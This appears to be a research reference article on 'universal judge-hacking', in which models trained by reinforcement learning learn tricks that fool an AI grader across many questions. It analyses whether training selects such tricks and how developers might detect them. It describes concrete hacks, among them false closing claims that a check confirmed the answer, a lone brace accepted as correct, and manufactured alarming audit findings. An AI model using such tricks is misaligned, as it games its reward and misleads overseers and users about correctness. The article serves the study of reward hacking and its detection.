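# Universal judge-hacking: tricks that fool an AI judge on many questions, and whether reinforcement learning selects for them

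## Judge-hacking and what makes it universal

Judge-hacking occurs when a language model learns to get higher scores from the AI system that grades it without giving more correct answers. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and a second language model that scores its answers is called the judge. A policy might learn, for example, to end every solution with a sentence saying that an independent check has confirmed the result. If that sentence makes the judge accept more wrong answers, training will make it more common, and the policy will seem to keep improving to anyone who looks only at the judge's scores.

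A habit like that would be a universal judge-hack, since it works on many questions. Many hacks are very different. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a small policy's solution to a word problem in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out each person's number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times the policy's size, accepts the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Nothing in the solution would obviously help on a different question.

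Training a model against a judge could produce one habit that fools the judge across questions, many unrelated mistakes that each happen to get past it, or some of both. Which of these it tends to produce is an open question, and the answer matters in practice because a single habit and many unrelated mistakes need different tests and fixes.

### How a policy trains against a judge

Some tasks need no AI judge because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models after pretraining, introduced the usual name for training with rewards from such checks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way. It avoided learned graders for maths and code because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the models being trained hack them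 in large training runs. For general requests, which no rule can grade, DeepSeek used learned reward models, which resemble AI judges but output a score instead of a written verdict. It used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking.

Most of what people want from a language model can't be graded by a rule. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind give the example of code. Tests can show that a program works, but not that another programmer could maintain it. Human graders are too slow to review the work of AI agents, because a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Brown-Cohen and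 Kenton therefore expect developers to use current models to grade the next ones during training. They also observe that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

In each training step, the policy samples several answers to each question in a batch. The judge reads each answer alongside its question and gives a verdict, which a program converts to a number. An update to the policy's weights then makes the high-scoring answers a little more likely and the low-scoring ones a little less likely. In Wang's runs, each step covers eight grade-school maths problems with eight sampled answers each. The judge is shown the problem and the proposed solution and asked whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No. The more strongly it favours "Yes" over "No", the higher the reward. The judge's weights stay frozen throughout.

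Wang's update rule, which several of the other experiments in this field share, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i, meaning the size and direction of the push it receives, is

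$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers, giving each a reward of 1, and rejects the other six, giving each 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about +0.6. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no learning signal. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), links this dependence on the other answers in the group to the large number of answers per question in typical GRPO runs. DeepSeek used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps.

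The formula contains no term for correctness. If the judge accepts one wrong answer in a group and rejects the rest, that answer is reinforced exactly as much as a right answer would have been in its place. GRPO compares answers within a single question, but the policy uses the same weights for every question, so an update from a problem about pictures can change how the policy writes about trains.

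To see any of this happening, researchers need ground truth: a check on correctness that neither the judge nor the reward uses. This is why so much of the research takes place in mathematics, where answer keys exist. The experimenter trains the policy as though there were no key and takes the key out only to measure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls it a hidden anchor and uses it to compute the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Zhou's decomposition of a judge's pass rate is worth having in view:

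$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR}$$

Here TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate can rise because the policy gets more answers right or because the judge accepts more of the wrong ones, and the pass rate alone does not show which.

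Researchers can also optimize against a judge without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, they draw N answers to a question and keep the one the judge scores highest. Even a small N will turn up a fair number of hacks. If a policy produces a judge-fooling answer to some question once in twenty tries, ten draws have a 40% chance of including at least one. But selection doesn't change the policy's weights, so a trick that fooled the judge on one question is no more likely to appear in answers to the next.

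### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "universal judge-hacking" arose from that difference between selection and training. In 2026 Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, published *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* on the forum LessWrong. The study uses best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for training runs. Under "Limitations", the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot show how behaviour generalises from one question to another. They say this might matter because "universal judge-hacking" behaviours "may be selected for in RL".

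The post adds only an intention to compare the method with full training runs. It puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't define it or give an example. The context is generalisation across questions, which makes the intended meaning fairly clear, but "universal" could easily suggest a trick that fools every judge, or one that works on every sort of task, and those are different properties.

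### A working definition

The definition that follows is this reference's own. Take a behaviour s, such as the closing sentence about an independent check, and a question x. The hack gain of s on x is the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers that show the behaviour, minus its acceptance rate for wrong answers that do not:

$$g(s, x) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong answer to } x \text{ with } s) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong answer to } x \text{ without } s)$$

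The behaviour is a universal judge-hack if the gain is positive on most questions, including questions the policy never saw in training. It is a question-specific hack if the gain is positive on one or a few questions and roughly zero elsewhere.

The table below gives a worked example with invented numbers. The policy trained on questions 1 and 2 but not on questions 3 and 4. The four middle columns give the percentage of wrong answers that the judge accepts, with the hack gain in brackets. The last two columns are based on a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and a policy that ordinarily gets 40% of its answers right.

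| Behaviour | Question 1 (trained) | Question 2 (trained) | Question 3 (unseen) | Question 4 (unseen) | Judge's pass rate, unseen questions | Right answers, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 48% | 40% |
| Closes by announcing that an independent check confirmed the result | 65 (+45) | 70 (+40) | 65 (+40) | 55 (+40) | 72% | 40% |
| Averages two speeds where the problem calls for total distance over total time | 20 (0) | 85 (+55) | 25 (0) | 15 (0) | 48% | 40% |
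| Puts the answer back into the problem and reworks it if it fails | 15 (−5) | 30 (0) | 20 (−5) | 15 (0) | 61% | 60% |

The closing announcement is a universal hack. Averaging the speeds is a question-specific hack, because it works only when the judge makes the same mistake as the policy, and no question except question 2, which involves a journey in two parts, allows that mistake. Reworking the answer is a real skill. It reduces the number of wrong answers but barely changes how the judge treats those that remain.

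The raw acceptance rate for wrong answers that show a behaviour is not enough to measure its effect, because judges accept many wrong answers before anyone has trained against them. Across the twelve pairings of policy and judge in Wang's study, the false-positive rate at the start of training ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, at thresholds set so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. If the judge at the top of that range accepted 55% of wrong answers containing a certain phrase, the phrase would not have raised the acceptance rate. Choosing the baseline takes some care when a behaviour replaces the answer instead of adding to it. A policy that submits only a punctuation mark has no underlying solution to compare, so the natural baseline is the policy's ordinary wrong answers to the same question.

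"Most questions" is deliberately loose. Taken literally, it includes a behaviour that gains one percentage point on 51% of questions, which would hardly matter, so any measurement has to report both the size of the gain and the share of questions that show it. The definition also doesn't specify how often the policy produces the behaviour. A judge may be vulnerable to a universal hack that no policy ever produces, in which case training can't reinforce it. A universal hack also doesn't require the policy to reason about its grader, since a phrase can become more common during training without such reasoning.

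### Breadth across questions, judges and tasks

"Universal" here means that a trick works across many questions, for a given judge and kind of task. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured something very close to this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They represented each of 14 known tricks by a short text and submitted it in place of an answer to 471 maths problems. One small model built for checking answers accepted a single opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of the problems. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted it on 84.7%. These judges had the reference answer in their prompts, so including it doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject such tricks. Six of the seven judges in the study were good at grading the policy's ordinary answers, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) between 0.93 and 0.99. For those six, the baseline is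 low, so most of a figure like 63% is hack gain.

A trick can be close to universal across questions for one judge and still fail against a similar judge. Lyu and colleagues also tried the brace on Qwen3.8-27B, a later model in the same series as the judge that accepted it 84.7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B accepted it on none of the 471 problems.

The reverse may also occur, with wrong answers that fool several judges but share no common trick. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own answers to grade-school maths problems, trained it on those grades, then showed its wrong answers to judges from other companies. After training, the false-positive rate of a Llama judge had risen from 0.48 to 0.57 and that of a Gemma judge from 0.76 to 0.92, though neither was used in the training. Zhou describes the wrong answers as cleanly laid out but arithmetically wrong, shorter on average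 than before, with no sign of surface gaming. They may have little else in common. Evidence that a policy's wrong answers fool several judges is therefore not evidence of a universal hack in the sense used here, although people sometimes confuse the two.

Hacking can also generalise across kinds of task. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding exercises whose rewards the models could exploit. The models also hacked held-out exercises with a different structure. A fixed phrase probably wouldn't work across such exercises, since an exploit in one need not exist in another. The models presumably learned something more general, perhaps a readiness to look for exploits. A judge-hack can be much narrower than this and still count as universal. For example,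 a brace that works on 84.7% of maths problems would qualify even if it worked on nothing else.

### Why a test on unseen questions can miss it

Developers usually test a model on questions held back from training, to check that it hasn't merely memorised its training material. This works well against question-specific hacks. In the invented table, the policy that averages speeds raises its pass rate on the two training questions from 51% to about 67%, but its pass rate on unseen questions stays at 48%, so the hack is easy to detect. But the policy with the closing announcement scores 72% on unseen questions, while the policy that has learned a real skill scores 61%, so a developer who had only the judge's scores would pick the policy with the hack.

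Real training runs produce the same misleading curve. In one of Wang's runs, a policy with half a billion parameters trained against a judge six times its size. Over 150 steps, the share of the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the Google DeepMind blog post, saw this with far stronger models. They trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. On held-out problems, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. A comparison run using RLVR, where the reward comes from an answer key, reached about 77%.

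In those runs, the gap between reward on training questions and reward on held-out questions was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. Part of what generalised to the held-out questions was the hacking, which should concern anyone who relies on held-out reward, because a small gap is usually a sign that the model has learned something good. Kenton and colleagues do not know why the gap differs. A universal hack would produce this pattern, since it raises reward equally on both sets of questions. But the difference may instead come from memorisation, because a policy trained on an answer key can memorise answers to particular training problems, and this would widen the RLVR gap whatever the judge-trained policy was doing.

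All of these curves show that the learned behaviour carries over to new questions, which is half of the definition, but they do not show that it is a single behaviour. A policy that drifts towards fluent, confident, wrong solutions will also raise its held-out acceptance, with a different error each time, and the answers that fooled the judge in Wang's study mostly look like this. To distinguish one habit from many errors, someone has to isolate the habit and measure its gain on each question.

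Judge-hacking matters more once the model is in use, because the model keeps the habits it learned in training but the judge is no longer there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* documents a mild case, which involved a style tic and no wrong answers. It reports that a reward signal in training had favoured mentions of goblins and similar creatures, in connection with a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered it, but had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did. If the reward signal had instead favoured false assurances that an answer had passed a check, users would have seen those assurances.

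A single habit can at least be traced. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and for later training the company could remove the reward and filter out data containing creature words. Someone who knows about the brace can reject it with one line of code, but no comparable filter will catch a policy that makes arithmetic errors, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

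## The view that RL favours tricks that pay on many questions

There is a simple argument that reinforcement learning should make a trick that works on many questions much more common than one that works on a single question, even if both earn the same reward each time they succeed. A brace that fools the judge on most maths problems can earn reward in every batch. Because the policy uses the same weights for all questions, each reward should also make the brace more common on the other questions. A wrong sum that fools the judge on only one problem can earn reward only when that problem comes up again, which might happen ten times in a typical run.

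Most of the doubt about this argument is over whether rewarding a trick on one question makes it more common on others.

### What shared weights do to a behaviour

Suppose there are M training questions, and the judge gives reward R(x, y) to answer y on question x. Training pushes up the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

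where θ stands for the policy's weights and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x. The policy gradient is the direction in weight space that raises J fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A is the advantage, computed here without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each question contributes one term to the sum, and all the terms act on the same θ.

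Now take a single behaviour, such as closing with the announcement that an independent check has confirmed the result. Let p_x be the probability that an answer to question x shows it. Let Δ_x be the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus the average reward of answers without it. It is easiest to work with the log-odds, log(p_x / (1 − p_x)), and to split them into a part b that all questions share and a part u_x that belongs to question x alone. The gradient on each part is then

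$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} p_x(1-p_x)\,\Delta_x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_x} = \frac{1}{M}\,p_x(1-p_x)\,\Delta_x$$

Every question updates the shared part, b, while each private part is updated only by its own question. If the closing announcement raises the reward on a thousand questions, b receives a thousand positive terms. A botched sum that raises the reward on one question contributes one positive term, and on any question where it spoils an answer the judge would otherwise have accepted, Δ_x is negative and lowers b.

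The reward gap differs from the hack gain because the hack gain is measured only on wrong answers, while training responds to all answers. If the announcement changes neither the solution nor how the judge treats right answers, its reward gap is the hack gain multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. For example, if the hack gain is 40 points and the policy gets 40% of answers right, the reward gap is 24 points. If the policy improves to 90% right, the gap shrinks to 4 points, so training reinforces the habit less as the policy gets better.

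A trick that replaces the solution can even have a negative gap. One judge in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's study accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems. If a policy's ordinary answers passed that judge 90% of the time, a brace would earn less reward on average than those answers. Training would then make the policy less likely to output the brace, although the brace would still count as a universal hack.

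### Counting the visits

If a training set has 1,000 questions and each of 300 steps uses 32 of them, training makes 9,600 visits, or about ten to each question. With eight answers per visit, as in Wang's runs, the policy writes 76,800 answers in all and about 77 to each question.

If the closing announcement appears in one answer in a hundred at the start, the first step should contain two or three examples, and the whole run would contain 768 even if the habit never became more common. A question-specific hack that appears in one in a hundred answers to its own question would appear an average of 0.77 times in the whole run, with a 46% chance of never appearing.

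The comparison is slightly unfair, because there may be many question-specific hacks. If each of the 1,000 questions had its own hack at a rate of 1%, the run would also contain 768 examples of these, and the judge might give them as much undeserved reward in total. But rewarding the announcement makes it more common on the following questions, which leads to more examples, more reward and so on. Rewarding a botched sum can lead to more examples only when the same question returns, about 31 steps later, and this can happen only about ten times.

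Compounding gives the universal trick a large advantage. While a behaviour is rare, each rewarded visit raises its log-odds by roughly kΔp, where k is a learning rate, Δ is the reward gap and p is the behaviour's current rate. This lowers 1/p by about kΔ, so a behaviour that starts at rate p₀ needs roughly 1/(kΔp₀) visits to become common. The universal trick has a thousand times as many visits available, so it can start a thousand times rarer than a question-specific hack with the same reward gap and still become common in the same run. This assumes perfect transfer between questions. If only a tenth of each increase carries over, the advantage falls to about a hundredfold.

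Averaging within a batch also favours tricks that work on many questions. The weight updates from 32 questions add up to 32 times the length of a single update if they all point in the same direction, but only about √32, or 5.7, times if they reinforce unrelated quirks and so point in roughly unrelated directions.

With GRPO, at most 9,600 visits are useful, because a visit gives the policy no learning signal if the judge accepts all eight answers. The pressure towards the trick also disappears once every answer contains it, though nothing in the reward pushes the policy to drop it.

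### Meinke's toy model

In *Physics of RL* (2026), Alex Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research presents a small mathematical model of this kind of selection. The model is about reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on it. Meinke asks when training should produce a policy that habitually reasons this way, given that a policy could also earn high reward without representing reward at all. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every training task.

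The model sorts every rollout (one complete attempt at a task) into those that use reward-seeking and those that don't. In environment i, which might be one task or a family of similar tasks, the expected reward is

$$R_i = p_i\, r_i + (1-p_i)\, l_i$$

Here p is the propensity for reward-seeking, r is the average reward when the policy seeks reward, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. Meinke calls r the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because l comes from habits that may be of little use elsewhere. The difference r − l is the skill gap.

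All three quantities can change during training. Write p, r and l as sigmoid functions of underlying variables z, x and y, so that each stays between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on the expected reward, with transfer between environments added, then gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \alpha_z \sum_j C^{z}_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(r_j-l_j)$$

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha_x \sum_j C^{x}_{ij}\; p_j\, r_j(1-r_j)$$

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \alpha_y \sum_j C^{y}_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, l_j(1-l_j)$$

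The equation for z has the same form as the gradient on a behaviour's log-odds above, with the skill gap in place of the reward gap. In the other two equations, each skill improves with practice, in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so reward-seeking skill hardly improves while reward-seeking is rare. The α terms, which Meinke calls learnabilities, set the speed of learning. The C terms set how much an update in environment j moves the policy in environment i.

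Meinke compares the result to replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use to describe how types grow in number when they outperform the rest of a population.

With a single environment, reward-seeking can start out rare and still win in two ways. It may already earn more reward than the local skill, provided the local skill doesn't improve too quickly. Or it may have no advantage at first but be so easy to learn that it soon earns more. Speed matters in both cases because the local skill gets nearly all the practice at the beginning.

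Adding environments speeds up the learning of a strategy that transfers well between them, but not of a local skill that doesn't transfer. If all N environments are alike and each transfers a fraction c of its updates to every other, the learning rate is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. Meinke uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to win out over local skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

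A hand calculation for a simple case shows where the line comes from. Suppose the general strategy always earns 0.7, the local skill starts at 0.5 and doesn't transfer, the propensity transfers perfectly, and all learnabilities are 1. While the strategy is rare, 1/p falls at a rate of N(0.7 − l). The local skill reaches 0.7 after a time that doesn't depend on N, and the gap integrated over that time is about 0.34. So 1/p falls by about 0.34N before the strategy loses its advantage, and the strategy takes off if 0.34N is more than the starting value of 1/p. This takes about 300 environments for a strategy that starts at 1%, and about 3,000 for one that starts at 0.1%.

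Meinke also simulated less tidy cases, with up to 10,000 environments scattered as points in a space. Transfer between two environments depended on the distance between their points, and starting rates and learnabilities varied at random. The same kind of scaling appeared in all three arrangements of points, including one in 100 dimensions. The slopes are the informative part of these results because Meinke rescaled the distances to make the arrangements comparable.

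These results come from equations and simulations, not from training a language model, and Meinke advises against taking the details too seriously. The equations assume that transfers simply add up, that every rollout fits cleanly into one of two classes, and that improving at a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve the policy's performance when it does seek reward. The proposed next step is to build small test cases with language models. An experimenter would choose environments where reward-seeking increases reward, fine-tune a model until it does some reward-seeking, and then train it on each environment alone to measure transfer. If the equations are right, training on several environments at once should need less of that initial fine-tuning. Meinke thinks it would be hopeless to check the assumptions on existing large training runs.

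### From reasoning about the grader to a stock phrase

A stock phrase is much simpler than reasoning about a grader, but Meinke notes that most of the discussion applies to any pattern of thought that helps on a large enough part of training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay which Meinke builds on, is broader still. It treats a pattern as selected to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, with some patterns also more likely than others from the start. The "motivations" it covers can be as slight as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, so they would easily include a habit of announcing checks.

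One commenter on Meinke's post classified AI systems by whether they plan ahead and whether they try to change the grading process or treat it as fixed. In one of the four combinations, a policy games its task a little by chance, earns reward for it, and does it more and more without a plan. This describes a surface judge-hack well. Another commenter imagined training an AI to promote dumbbells and getting one that promotes dumbbells with arms attached. A reply called this plain misgeneralisation, which might go unnoticed but wouldn't resist detection. A policy that has picked up a stock phrase should be no harder to detect than this.

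The equation for propensity therefore applies unchanged to a stock phrase, while the equation for skill mostly doesn't apply. A policy can get better at working out what its grader rewards, but whether a fixed phrase succeeds depends on the judge, whose weights are frozen. Training may improve the wording, but if it doesn't, the phrase has to earn reward from the start, because practice alone won't make it more effective.

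Meinke's argument works best when the environments are diverse enough that local skills don't transfer between them. A thousand maths problems are not diverse in this sense, because arithmetic transfers from one problem to another, though botched sums may not. The critical diversity is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a universal hack will beat question-specific ones, but a poor guide to whether it will beat learning mathematics.

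Appended phrases have a further advantage over the strategy in the toy model. The policy can add a closing announcement to any solution it writes, so the announcement benefits from every improvement in the mathematics. Meinke mentions a similar variant of the model, in which progress on the local skill also raises the reward from reward-seeking, and expects reward-seeking to win more easily there. Better mathematics reduces the extra reward from the announcement but can't eliminate it while the policy still gets some answers wrong.

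One commenter thought the model should account for the effort each skill takes. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, one general skill takes less effort than many local ones, so training should settle on it however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill, the policy would do better to put that effort directly into the local skill. Both intuitions seem right for long reasoning about a grader, which uses up tokens and attention, but they hardly matter for a closing sentence of a dozen words. A brace in place of a full solution saves tokens, so a penalty on long answers would favour it.

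### More variety for the same compute

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to quantify arguments that researchers have so far mostly made in words, so that they can compare and test them. Apollo Research verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines, extending the subject from a toy model to measurements on real training.

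The variety of the training questions is one pressure worth measuring this way. In *Physics of RL*, training continues until nothing changes, so each new environment adds training. With a fixed amount of compute, more questions mean fewer visits to each. Variety might still favour a universal hack, and the visit count gives a rough idea of why. The table keeps the run at 9,600 visits, with eight answers per visit, and changes only the number of questions. Both hacks start at a rate of 1%, and the figures ignore any growth in that rate during training.

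| Questions in the training set | Visits to each question | Expected appearances of a question-specific hack on its question | Expected appearances of a universal hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 7.7 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.77 | 768 |
| 9,600 | 1 | 0.08 | 768 |

With 9,600 questions, the policy never sees a question twice, so a hack that works on only one question has no second chance to earn reward. A universal hack can still earn reward throughout training. Developers usually add variety to stop a model from memorising its training set, and it should still do that. But variety doesn't protect against a hack that works across questions, and it reduces the competition from hacks that work on only one.

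Varied training gives a general strategy a relative advantage but doesn't guarantee that it will emerge. Measurements of reward-seeking in trained models disagree so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce in the open model Olmo 3.

There is better evidence that a slight pressure can shape a policy if training applies it consistently. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed from a judge to the policy through the judge's scores. The experimenters had two judges score every answer and split the reward into two parts. The shared part c was the average of the two scores, and the trait part s was half the difference between them. They then trained on

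$$r = c + \alpha s$$

With α = 1 this is the original reward. With α = 0 the policy no longer picked up the trait in either of the two conditions tested, although it still learned the required format. The trait part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference to the transfer in two conditions, so the order of the answers was enough to transfer the trait.

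A judge's bias towards a certain closing sentence could be equally hard to see in the scores and still add up over thousands of visits. Whether it will add up is hard to predict. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, changing only the sentence that set the persona could remove the transfer, and no property of the starting policy explained which wordings had strong or weak effects.

### Whether reinforcement carries over

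The argument so far assumes transfer. One commenter on Meinke's post, who mostly liked it, noted that training on varied environments favours general patterns if updates to those patterns transfer. The commenter saw a case for reward-seeking, since thinking about reward might help a policy apply what it learned on one task to another, but added that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies for that context more obvious and easier to learn.

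In the split between b and the u_x, the gradient on the shared part is large when a trick earns reward on many questions. A real network has no separate parameter for b, though. It may store the habit as something close to "end solutions this way", or as several narrower habits that each apply only under certain conditions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes one way such a habit could transfer broadly. A model may have higher-level features, between its inputs and the low-level features that select its next token, that stay the same across environments. Training may reinforce these features along with the output. If announcing a check depends on a feature like "sound like a careful mathematician", rewarding one announcement could strengthen that whole manner of writing. A phrase tied to the wording of a particular problem would spread much less.

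Whether a trick spreads across questions should also depend on how well the policy can tell tasks apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives. Such training may produce a generalist, a policy that behaves differently in each environment, or a policy that keeps changing strategies, depending on how distinguishable the environments are and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. Grade-school maths problems in a single format look much alike, so a trick learned on some of them has a good chance of spreading to the rest. With a mixture of code, essays and medical questions, each with its own judge prompt, the policy could more easily use a trick only where it earns reward.

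*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) states the general expectation that a model's propensities and skills generalise across domains according to how similar the domains are. This complicates the advice drawn from critical diversity. In the toy model, the speed of a general strategy depends on 1 + (N − 1)c, so doubling the number of environments gains almost nothing if the new ones are different enough to halve the average transfer c. Meinke's simulations allow for distance, but the favourable result also requires reward-seeking to transfer at least as well as the local skills. For a judge-hack, this means comparing how well the phrase and the question-specific errors transfer. It seems very likely that the phrase transfers better than an error in adding 5, 8 and 28, but only a training run can show how much better.

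### Honest skills benefit too

The sum over questions does not distinguish a hack from an honest skill. A commenter on Meinke's post gave the example of arithmetic, a skill that probably generalises well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Someone replied in agreement and guessed that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope to get from training. The selection argument is therefore a reason to expect general behaviours, but we need a further reason to expect those behaviours to be hacks.

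One possible reason is that the hack earns more reward. In the invented example from the previous section, announcing a check added 24 points to the pass rate on unseen questions, and reworking answers that failed a check added 13. If both habits started out equally common, training would reinforce the announcement nearly twice as strongly. The announcement is also easier to produce, since a policy can write the sentence without being able to carry out the check. A policy might well learn both habits. Once reworking has raised accuracy to 60%, the announcement adds only 16 points instead of 24.

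There may be many general behaviours that RL could select. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues something similar about motivations: reward-seeking is one of a family that would all do as well as possible in training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to emerge rather than the others. It is also far from certain that any of them will emerge. Redwood Research says that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the exploit, could make well-aligned motivations nearly as successful.

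Developers can also change which general behaviour training favours by including questions on which the hack earns less reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They began with two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the findings looked, and the other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a behaviour planted in their instructions. Haiku hacked both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established.

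Manufactured alarm is a good candidate for a universal hack, because an auditor can produce it whatever the target is hiding. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts into 14 types of strategy and found that the hacked auditors had become aggressive and manipulative, or had started pressing targets for confessions. These types are broad, so one type could include several tricks, and the results don't give a hack gain for any single trick.

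A judge that compared two investigations of the same target worked better, together with training on targets that had nothing to hide. Rosu and Wang found that these harmless targets were needed to keep false alarms low. In the sum over questions, they add negative terms for manufactured alarm but not for careful investigation. With half of each batch devoted to this kind of calibration, the small auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

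The same remedy is harder to apply to a closing announcement, since the judge may fall for it on every question. Someone would have to add questions with an answer key, so that a wrong answer loses reward regardless of how the response ends. Another commenter on Meinke's post suggested rewarding responses for staying on task, and called this a band-aid. It would do little against closing announcements, because a solution that ends with a false assurance is still on task.

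### When a local trick wins

RL can still reinforce a question-specific hack more than a universal trick if the hack is much more common at the start. Suppose the policy makes a certain mistake in half its answers to one question, and the judge accepts it. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for that mistake. If a universal trick appears in one answer in 100,000, its p(1 − p) summed over all 1,000 questions is only 0.01. With equal reward gaps and perfect transfer, the mistake gets 25 times the push that the universal trick gets from the entire training set. The universal trick may not even appear, because the expected number of examples in 76,800 answers is 0.77.

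Early advantages like this tend to grow. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it explores first. The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves the same way because a strategy gets practice only when the policy uses it. A behaviour's exposure is the rate at which it earns undeserved reward, which depends on both its starting propensity and the judge's errors. A universal trick with very low exposure may never become common.

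Tricks that work on single questions can also remove the reward advantage that a universal trick would need. If the policy already makes a judge-fooling mistake in half its answers to most questions, training can raise the rate on each question separately until the judge accepts nearly every answer. GRPO then has almost no reward differences within a group to learn from. A universal trick that first appeared at that stage would still fool the judge, but it would get no more reward than the other answers in its group.

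## The view that starting habits and judge errors decide which trick wins

Training can reward a trick only if the policy already tries it now and then and the judge accepts it. Most tests of AI judges check only the second condition, by submitting nonsense strings and counting how many the judge accepts, so they can wrongly predict whether a policy will learn to hack the judge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small reasoning model to judge maths answers. The model accepted many nonsense strings, but a policy trained against it didn't hack it. They then fine-tuned the same model to grade more accurately, and a policy trained against the fine-tuned judge did hack it.

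Lyu and colleagues think the policy also helps determine which trick wins. They predict which trick will become common first from its exposure, which is how often the policy produces the trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In tests on 46 training runs, exposure was a much better predictor than either rate alone.

### Calculating exposure

If the policy writes N answers per training step, a trick with propensity p̂ and false-positive rate FPR should earn

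$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

undeserved rewards per step at the start of training. Each step in these runs had 32 questions with eight answers each, so N is 256, and the exposures in this section are all in rewards per step.

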